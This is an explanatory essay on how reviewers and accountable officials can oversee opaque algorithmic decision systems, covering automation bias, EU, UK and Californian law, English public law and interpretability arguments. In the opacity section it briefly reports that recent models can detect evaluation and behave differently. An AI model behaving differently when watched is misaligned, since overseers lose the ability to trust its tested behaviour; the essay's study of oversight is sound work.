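# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions by people who do not understand how the algorithm decides

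## What it means to answer for an algorithm's decisions

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person or a case, using written rules, a statistical model or a language model. Government agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use such systems in deciding who gets a benefit, a loan, a treatment or a job. An organisation that uses one usually names someone to answer for the system's outputs, sometimes because the law requires it. This accountable person seldom built the system and often cannot follow how it turns the facts of a case into a result. Lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration disagree about whether anyone can properly answer for decisions under these conditions, which is also a practical problem for whoever holds the post.

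"Answering" has a fairly settled meaning in the study of government. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an official must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Software causes the most trouble when the official has to justify a decision. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) points out that a bank clerk who tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" has given a reason but not an explanation, just as "because I said so" does not explain to a child why there are no more sweets. On this account, an explanation must be relevant to the question the person asked, leave that person better able to act, and be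 at least roughly true.

A hypothetical but ordinary benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year. A statistical model, which an outside company trained on past claims, labels each claim "pay" or "refuse". A caseworker reviews every output before it takes effect and can override it with a different decision. A named head of service answers for the results to claimants, auditors and, if necessary, a court. Neither the caseworker nor the head of service can understand how the model works.

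### Three kinds of decision logic

Decision logic is how a system turns its inputs into an output, and what there is to understand about it depends on the kind of system.

Some algorithms follow rules that programmers wrote, such as refusing a claim if the household's savings exceed a set limit. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) puts Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which determine eligibility for public benefits, in this category. When these systems failed, it was typically because someone had coded a rule wrongly or the software had distorted a policy. A patient reader can check a written rule against the statute and still not know what the rule does. Nobody can hold thousands of intersecting rules in mind, and even a plain rule can have effects that nobody intended. In an example from Rystrøm and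 colleagues, a rule that declines anyone out of work for more than six months may also reject women on maternity leave.

A statistical model decides using weights that a training procedure derives from past cases. It might give a claim some points for irregular income, fewer for a long work record, and refuse it if the total is above a threshold. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, which gives each factor its own weight, so auditors can see which factors raise the score. Other statistical models, such as deep neural networks, combine the factors through so many intermediate steps that even experts cannot follow them. Auditors then have to test the model on cases and examine its outputs. The distinction is not sharp, because a regression with thousands of variables is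 also too complex to follow. The benefits office could have either kind of model, and its caseworkers would see the same word on the screen.

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is software that a company has trained on enormous amounts of text and that users instruct in ordinary words. An office might give it a claimant's letter and the benefit rules and ask whether to pay. The model computes its answer using a vast number of learned weights, and nobody can point to a particular weight that represents the claimant's savings. The model will also supply reasons on request. They read well, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees they reflect the actual basis of the decision. A caseworker may therefore not realize that a real explanation is missing, as they would if they had received only a score.

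Organisations usually get their language models from outside developers, which tempts them to rely on the developers' general benchmarks instead of testing the models on their own work. According to press reports from 2024, New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Models have become far more capable since, but in mid-2026 Rystrøm and colleagues knew of no evaluation that accurately measured how well agentic systems (language models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) perform administrative tasks.

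### The people involved

Discussions of "the human" in such arrangements often conflate four parties. The reviewer, who in the benefits office is the caseworker, checks individual outputs before they take effect. The accountable person, here the head of service, formally answers for the outputs but may never look at a claim. A manager, perhaps in another department, bought the system, perhaps years ago. The provider is the company that supplied it.

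Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the EU AI Act's terms for the two organisations. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. The benefits office is the deployer, and the caseworker, the buyer and the head of service all work for it.

Busuioc assigns different responsibilities to managers, individual decision-makers and providers. Managers who adopt a system are responsible for demanding tools that let officials give citizens reasons, having those tools independently vetted and monitored, and getting staff trained. Individual decision-makers are responsible for the outcomes of their cases, and if they rely on a model, they have to understand its broad parameters and likely failings. Providers are responsible for the systems they create. Busuioc does not separately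 list a head of service who neither chose the model nor decides claims, and whose answers depend on what the other three groups pass on.

Their powers differ as well. The caseworker has the claimant's file and can change one decision. The head of service has the yearly figures and can suspend the model. The buyer could have insisted on access to the weights before signing the contract, but afterwards the office has only the access the contract grants. The provider knows how it built the model but may know little about the people who claim from this office.

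### Approving and monitoring

The caseworker and the head of service also have different roles in the decision. Baum and Laux call a person a "gate" if the process needs their contribution, and a "switch" if they can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. The more common names are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The two are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. If the person does nothing, the suggestion therefore takes effect only at level six.

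No claim proceeds until the caseworker clicks. The head of service receives the figures only after the office has paid or refused the claims, so intervening can change only how the office handles later ones.

Requiring a person to approve each decision can leave every outcome unchanged. If a caseworker clicks "approve" on all 10,000 decisions, each payment or refusal depends on a click, but the results are the same as if the model had decided alone. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define without an agreed measure of what is safe enough. They also see a conflict between the two roles, because the approver is part of the process that an overseer has to watch from a distance.

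Approving each case at least keeps caseworkers engaged with the work, so the office should not necessarily turn them into monitors. Monitors have to stay alert to a process they take no part in, and they get less and less practice at doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and Baum and Laux think it still applies.

Formal authority to override an algorithm can have no practical effect, as Poland's job centres show. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers had the authority to change the category. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or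 forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The screens also made it hard to judge whether a category suited the job seeker.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 analysis by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the decision, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers formally had the means to intervene but not enough information or agency. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it makes a system seem safe without anyone having to show what the human achieves. They draw on the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies assume, without examining the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms at all.

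### Three sources of opacity

Of the four conditions, information is the one that a model's design can make impossible to meet. A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or cannot follow how it makes decisions. As Wood and Rebera (2026) stress in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, opacity depends on the person as well as the system, so a model can be clear to its engineer and opaque to a caseworker. Their paper and Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) both build on a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill in the person looking, and the complexity of the model itself. These sources call for different remedies, and training addresses only the lack of skill.

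Training overseers does not give them access to a secret method. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Rost thinks anyone with statistical training could assess its method if given access, but the company that owns it treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep consulting the score, with written warnings about its limits, although the court could not verify the method. Removing this kind of opacity requires disclosure through a contract, a statute or a court order.

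Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, advise against accepting claims of secrecy without scrutiny. Organisations say that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let applicants game the system, but both arguments can be used to hide bias or inefficiency. The paper proposes starting with error rates and how errors are distributed across groups, because these figures reveal neither a trade secret nor a way to cheat. The head of service could ask for them even with no prospect of seeing the algorithm's weights.

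Training can fix a lack of skill. A course can teach a caseworker what a weight is, what a score of 14 out of 20 means, and which facts about a claimant the model never receives. The main obstacle is money. Busuioc observes that public bodies buy these systems for people who are experts in benefits or sentencing rather than statistics, often under budget pressure that also leaves little money for building expertise.

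Training caseworkers does not make the system they oversee less complex. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. When a system is opaque in practice, a competent person could follow any single step, but there are too many connections to follow them all, and the provider may retrain the model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. When a system is opaque in principle, nobody can understand it, including its developers. Language models are opaque in both ways. Knowing this is of some use to a trained caseworker, who will still be unable to trace why the system marked a particular claim "refuse".

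Sometimes the buyer can avoid a complex model. Busuioc cites research in which simple models with two or three factors predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Where a simple model does as well, choosing it helps the accountable person more than any training course could. This is less often possible when the inputs are letters, images or speech, which simple models handle badly.

Cofone and Strandburg think that people overstate technical opacity, since a provider can disclose much about even the most inscrutable model, including what data it learned from and the main design choices. These facts would help the head of service guess which claimants the model is likely to get wrong, but they would not explain a particular refusal. Rost identifies a further obstacle, beyond secrecy and complexity, for the most capable systems. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating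 them and behave differently, so even someone with full access to the weights cannot be sure how they will behave in use.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who could inspect how the model decides might not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. In the benefits office, the caseworker might confirm a "refuse" that the claimant's own papers contradict, then let through a "pay" without noticing a forged payslip because the model did not flag it.

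Expertise does little to protect reviewers from bias towards an algorithm's output. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Reviewers defer partly because the system seems to handle material they feel unqualified to judge, so opacity makes the bias worse. They also defer to protect themselves, because a reviewer who overrides an output that later proves correct may have to explain why. Busuioc adds that automated tools can act as a "moral buffer", so that people feel the decision is less their own.

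Reviewers can also defer selectively, which changes the outcome for the worse. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Busuioc discusses, members of the public used an algorithm's risk scores when judging defendants. The way they used the scores raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS would have the deployer presume that the system is deciding by itself and design the safeguards for that. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". Telling reviewers to disagree more often may not help, because they can also override correct outputs. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person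 and improved it when the person was better. If that holds for the benefits office, a better model makes the caseworker's review harder to justify on accuracy alone, and the justification then depends on the errors that only a person with the file would catch.

The caseworker and the head of service may both be unable to tell when the model is wrong. A wrong "refuse" looks the same as a right one on the caseworker's screen. The head of service sees how many claims the office paid and refused and how often caseworkers overrode the model, but a low number of overrides could mean either that the model is nearly always right or that caseworkers have stopped reading the files. Some of the people the office wrongly refuses will appeal, but those it wrongly pays have little reason to write in.

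## What the law requires the accountable person to know

None of the main EU, British or Californian rules on automated decisions expressly requires anyone to understand how a system computes its outputs. Under the EU AI Act, overseers must be able to understand what a system does well and badly. Under California's rules, the test is whether a reviewer can interpret an output, and in English public law it is whether officials made reasonable inquiries before relying on one. A British regulator's draft guidance goes furthest. It says reviewers should understand the system's "logic", but does not define the word.

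The rules also rarely mention the accountable person. They impose duties on organisations, and when they describe an individual, it is usually the reviewer. In the benefits office, the standards of understanding therefore apply mainly to the caseworker, and the head of service must be able to prove that the caseworker meets them.

### Capacities and limitations in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The benefits office's statistical model would almost certainly be high-risk.

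Software that only applies rules written by people probably would not count as an AI system under the Act. The Act's definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text, covers machines that infer from their input how to generate an output. A European office that ran rule-based benefits software like that of Florida or Texas would probably have none of the duties below, even if the rules were badly coded.

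Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

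A caseworker can know a model's capacities and limitations without knowing how it reaches its decisions. For example, the caseworker might know that the model is wrong about one in eight self-employed claimants, or that the provider trained it before the savings rules changed. Such limitations are as easy to learn about for a neural network as for a simple regression, if someone has measured the errors. A caseworker can therefore meet the Act's standard even when the system is opaque, but this depends on testing that the caseworker cannot do alone.

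Both articles leave room for purely formal compliance. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable understanding, and a provider could argue that a clear manual does so even if nobody at the office reads it. Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence but does not define it. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, which may settle some of these questions.

Authority can just as easily exist in name only, as it did for the Polish job advisers. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that an override gives little assurance if staff do not understand it or have no time to use it. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, was writing in a personal capacity.

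Article 86 also indirectly requires knowledge. People significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, so somebody at the benefits office has to know enough to write that explanation. A caseworker's own reasons for the decision can supply much of it, but if the caseworker simply followed the model, the office can explain little more than that.

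### AI literacy since July 2026

Article 4 of the Act applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

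Accounts of this change vary, perhaps partly because of earlier drafts. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, governments would only have encouraged literacy, but the final law keeps a duty on organisations. They still have to take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom, so one generic online course for everybody would be hard to defend. In the recitals, the legislators say that the old duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones in particular.

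The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A caseworker could meet this definition without knowing anything about the particular model they use.

The amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26, so a deployer of a high-risk system cannot use the softer Article 4 to justify appointing an incompetent overseer. The original Act's recital on deployers' duties says that the necessary competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". An organisation may therefore have no duty to bring its staff in general up to any level of AI literacy, but still have a duty to ensure that those who oversee a high-risk system have an adequate level.

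### When the EU duties begin

Article 4, the weakest of the Act's three provisions on understanding, has applied since February 2025. It will be the only one of the three that applies until 2 December 2027, when the more demanding duties for Annex III systems start. The EU had planned to apply those duties from August 2026.

If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the start date, the duties generally apply only once someone significantly changes its design. A bank that installed a credit model in 2025 and leaves the design alone might never have to comply. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

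The benefits office could therefore run its present model until August 2030 before it has to comply with Article 26(2). If it buys a new model in 2028, it has to appoint competent overseers from the first day. It is unclear whether a provider's routine retraining of a model counts as a significant change in its design, so an office that relies on the 2030 date should get the provider's view in writing.

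### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gives people extra protection when no person is really involved in a decision, rather than setting a standard for overseers. Articles 22A to 22D cover decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22A counts such a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement".

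Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person affected information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, an essay on British public law (Huq, 2026). Article 22D lets ministers define by regulation which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully.

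None of these articles says what the person has to understand. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, has tried to fill the gap in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (the initials stand for automated decision-making), a meaningful reviewer

- assesses the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
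- is able to influence that outcome,
- has the discretion and authority to change it,
- is "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", and
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, since designers finish their work before anyone decides a particular case. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

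A reviewer's training can therefore determine which set of rules an organisation must follow. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers read every file and can change any outcome, but nobody has taught them anything about the model. On a strict reading of the draft, their involvement is not meaningful. The office would then be making 10,000 solely automated decisions a year and would owe every claimant all the Article 22C safeguards.

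Organisations have a reason to avoid classifying their systems as automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, notes that many describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so to a significant extent. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not establish whether the people checking would have noticed an error.

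### What "logic" might mean

If understanding a system's logic means following how it reached a particular output, neither the reviewers of a language model nor its developers could qualify. Every significant decision that relied on such a model would count as solely automated, however carefully a person had read the file. The ICO can hardly have intended that, although the same draft warns that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully.

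A looser reading is that the reviewer should know which kinds of facts the system uses, roughly how they affect the result, and what information it never receives. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. EU law gives people in that position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand, and that handing over a mathematical formula is not enough.

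That judgment concerns what a company must tell the person affected, and it does not bind British courts. But it would be odd if a reviewer had to know the formula to count as involved, when the law treats the same formula as useless to the person affected.

In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. Anyone can understand how that system identifies lateness, so the example does not help with systems that are hard to understand. An example with a risk score from a neural network would have shown what the regulator expects of the benefits office.

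The ICO plans to publish final guidance and a revised impact assessment after its consultation. Anyone writing a reviewer's job description should first look for the final guidance and check whether it still lists "logic".

### What Parliament's human rights committee proposed

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law does not adequately protect people from harms caused by AI. Crick quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

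Independence goes beyond anything in the ICO's list, because a caseworker may understand a model very well and still be influenced by its label when assessing a claim. An office could take the requirement seriously by having caseworkers reach a provisional decision before they see the label, but this would slow the work and remove much of the reason for buying the model.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the main one of the committee's 20 formal recommendations is a dedicated AI Bill. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and both developers and deployers would have to carry out due diligence. The committee objected that developers can too easily pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks.

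None of this is law. The government had two months to reply and, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by the campaign group Privacy International, made no commitments in that time.

### Interpreting the output in California

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses already using this technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare have until 1 January 2027 to comply. As in the UK, the rules do not cover decisions with sufficient human involvement.

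California's definition of that involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the system's output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision. It does not require the reviewer to know how the system produced the output. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a county benefits office, but its caseworkers could probably meet the standard after a short course.

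How much reviewers would have to learn depends on the output. To understand a score of 14 out of 20, a caseworker has to know how often claims with that score turn out to be ineligible. To understand the word "refuse", a caseworker arguably has to know how often the model is wrong when it refuses a claim, even though the word seems to need no interpretation. A business that shows its reviewers only a label might therefore look compliant while telling them less than one that shows a score.

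The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has treated the issue more as one of working conditions. In March 2025, it began consulting on guidance about meaningful human intervention, and drew attention to pressures such as lack of time and unclear screens, which can affect even fully trained reviewers.

### The Uber and Ola cases

The Dutch authority also imposed the largest penalty in this area for a lack of review. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customer ratings were too low, and shut accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

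The complaints came from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority found in 2026 that Uber had broken the EU's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has ended the practices. It has also appealed, so the fine of €824,990,000 may change. Because the authority treated the decisions as fully automated, the published summary of the case does not cover how much a reviewer would have needed to know.

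An earlier Dutch case comes closer to that question. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that staff in a specialist risk team had made the decisions. The court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and level of knowledge they had.

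The ruling does not set a minimum qualification, but it matters in practice because the company had to supply the evidence and could not. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore have records showing who the reviewers were during the disputed period, what training they had and how they reached their decisions. Records assembled after a complaint will be less convincing.

The court ruled on the same day against Ola, another ride-hailing company, in a case mainly about transparency. Drivers were entitled to information about automated processing that included fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Complying required someone at Ola to understand those scores well enough to explain them, but that person did not have to be one of the reviewers.

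### The duty to inquire in English public law

When a British official really makes the decision and a model only advises, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply. Huq argues that the older *Tameside* duty still applies. Under this principle, which comes from a 1976 case, public authorities must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.

Tameside's newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. The education secretary thought there was too little time, especially because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to return to the plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the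 teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

A benefits office that follows a model's advice without finding out whether the model works is in a similar position. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly advises councils in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

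The head of service could satisfy this duty without seeing the model's weights. The model's reliability depends on the quality of the training data, the design and the testing, and the head of service can ask the provider about each. The office can also test the model on its own past claims. Of the duties here, this one fits the head of service best, because a caseworker handling one file cannot find out how the model performs across thousands.

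The law sets a low bar for how much an authority must find out before it decides. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court confirmed that it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information has to be so central that deciding without it was irrational.

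In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for it to have the relevant information. An office would therefore need to know more about a model that advises on discretionary hardship payments than about one that checks whether savings exceed a fixed limit.

Lawyers disagree about whether the *Tameside* test is strict enough for AI. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts it, and wants courts to apply closer scrutiny where AI contributes significantly to a decision or puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can cope, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central as officials rely on it more. On Huq's view, an office that had competently tested its model on local claims would probably withstand a legal challenge, but one that had no evidence of the model's accuracy, and whose caseworkers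 nearly always followed it, would be vulnerable. Huq's extension of the duty to AI systems is an argument about how courts should apply *Tameside*, and the head of service should not treat it as settled law.

### Which duties an inspector could test

Some of these duties concern things an inspector could look up or test, but others depend on adjectives that no regulator or court has yet defined precisely.

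| Duty | What an inspector could check | What remains a matter of wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Whether the organisation offers training suited to its staff and systems | How much anyone has to learn |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Whether the provider states known limitations, and whether the override and stop functions work | What it takes to "enable" understanding |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Who the overseers are, what training they had, and whether they have authority to override | Which competence is "necessary" |
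| UK GDPR, Article 22A, with the ICO's draft | Whether a person with power to change the outcome reviewed each case in time and left a record | "Meaningful" and "logic" |
| California's rules | Whether reviewers can say what a sample of outputs means | How well they must interpret them |
| *Tameside* | What the authority knew about the system's reliability when it decided | How little is irrational |

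Authority, timing and records are the easiest requirements to check, but an organisation can meet all of them without anyone understanding how the model decides. The benefits office could show an inspector 10,000 signed reviews, a training certificate for each caseworker and a written policy that permits overrides, even if its caseworkers had approved every wrong "refuse" the model produced.

California's standard comes closest to a test of understanding, because an inspector could show a reviewer ten outputs and ask what each one means. The Tameside duty is the most useful for questioning the head of service, who can be asked whether they had evidence of the model's error rate before relying on it. But none of these rules sets a minimum detection rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers override), and none expressly requires a deployer to measure it.

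## How much of the decision logic the person needs to understand

The law does not fix how much a reviewer or an accountable person must understand, so an organisation has to work it out from each person's role. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that people can properly answer for a decision only if they can follow how the system reached it. Others think good evidence of reliability is enough, as it is for many medicines. The dispute is easier to settle if "understanding" is divided by task, because overriding one decision, suspending a model and explaining a refusal all require different knowledge.

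### Four conditions for effective oversight

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a bad outcome only if they caused it and knew enough about the decision they faced. *Don't blame me* (2026) applies both conditions to people who oversee AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues expand them into four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which the EDPS later adopted. On their account, a person must meet all four to be an effective overseer.

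Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Mere observers lack it, as do people with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody acts on. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. A caseworker who may override any output but cannot tell which ones are doubtful has causal power without epistemic access.

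Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. People lack it when they are drunk, badly short of sleep, or doing a monitoring job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the person to want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may understand the system perfectly and still fail this condition.

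Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions as together sufficient for moral responsibility. If the head of service lacks epistemic access, the benefits office therefore has someone to blame for the errors, but that person is not morally responsible for preventing them. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that legal responsibility can differ.

More knowledge will not make up for the other conditions not being met. If caseworkers have to file a report after every override, some will let a doubtful output through to avoid writing one. Sterz and colleagues also say that overseers can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. They deliberately leave "enough" vague because it depends on the setting, so an organisation can use their conditions to decide what to look for but not how much of it to require.

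### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set conditions for the system as well as the people. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but also meant their account to cover automated decisions based on machine learning.

Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A system tracks the right property only if its output would change with that property and would stay the same if only the background changed.

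The benefits office could have a similar problem. Suppose caseworkers refused most past claims from one housing estate because a local employer issued faulty payslips. A model that learned from those decisions might refuse claims from the estate, and its accuracy would look good while the employer kept issuing faulty payslips. The office can test for this without seeing the model's weights by resubmitting some old claims with only the address changed. If the labels change, the model is using the address, but if they don't, it may still be using something that stands in for the address, such as the name of a school.

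The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both parts of the condition. The provider's engineers and the head of service could easily end up in the same position.

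Tracing is demanding, but it does not require anyone to follow the computation. The paper quotes Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and how well its operators are trained. A general could answer all of these questions without being able to read code, although the paper expresses doubt that commanders will manage even this much in practice.

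They also argue that users should check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. For the head of service, that means checking before the model processes its first claim.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. For example, an office that wanted to refuse eligible claimants could use a model that tracked its wishes exactly.

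### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls for models in which people can see how the factors combine when a lot depends on the decision. One example is a short list of rules that a machine-learning algorithm produced from Florida data. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. This is one of the simple models that did about as well as COMPAS.

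The usual alternative is to keep the complex model and add a simpler one that explains it. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so people could use it instead, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If the simpler model agrees with the benefits office's model on 90% of the 10,000 claims, it misdescribes at least 1,000 of them. Those errors are fairly easy to find because the two outputs differ. It is harder to detect when the simpler model reaches the same answer in a different way. For example, a simpler model meant to explain a reoffending model might use race when the original uses only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

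Readable models also help people take account of facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. They would notice if they could see the model. Complexity also leaves more room for clerical errors. COMPAS needs roughly 130 entries. If staff independently mistype 1% of entries, a form of that length has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

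Busuioc reaches a similar conclusion because public officials must give reasons for their decisions and cannot outsource that duty. Audits and certification help, but they examine the system in general, and a person who loses a benefit needs the rationale for their own case. Busuioc therefore argues that algorithms should not be secret or uninterpretable when the stakes for individuals are high. Another concern is that designers settle policy questions when they build a model. In the benefits office, one such question is how many eligible people it is acceptable to refuse to avoid paying one ineligible person. Officials cannot debate the answer if they do not know that the model contains one.

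Rudin's argument is strongest for data like the benefits office's, which is mostly meaningful figures such as income, savings and months in work. Simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data, and Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. The argument is weaker for claimants' letters, which simple models handle badly.

Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The head of service can ask bidders for that figure even if no law requires it.

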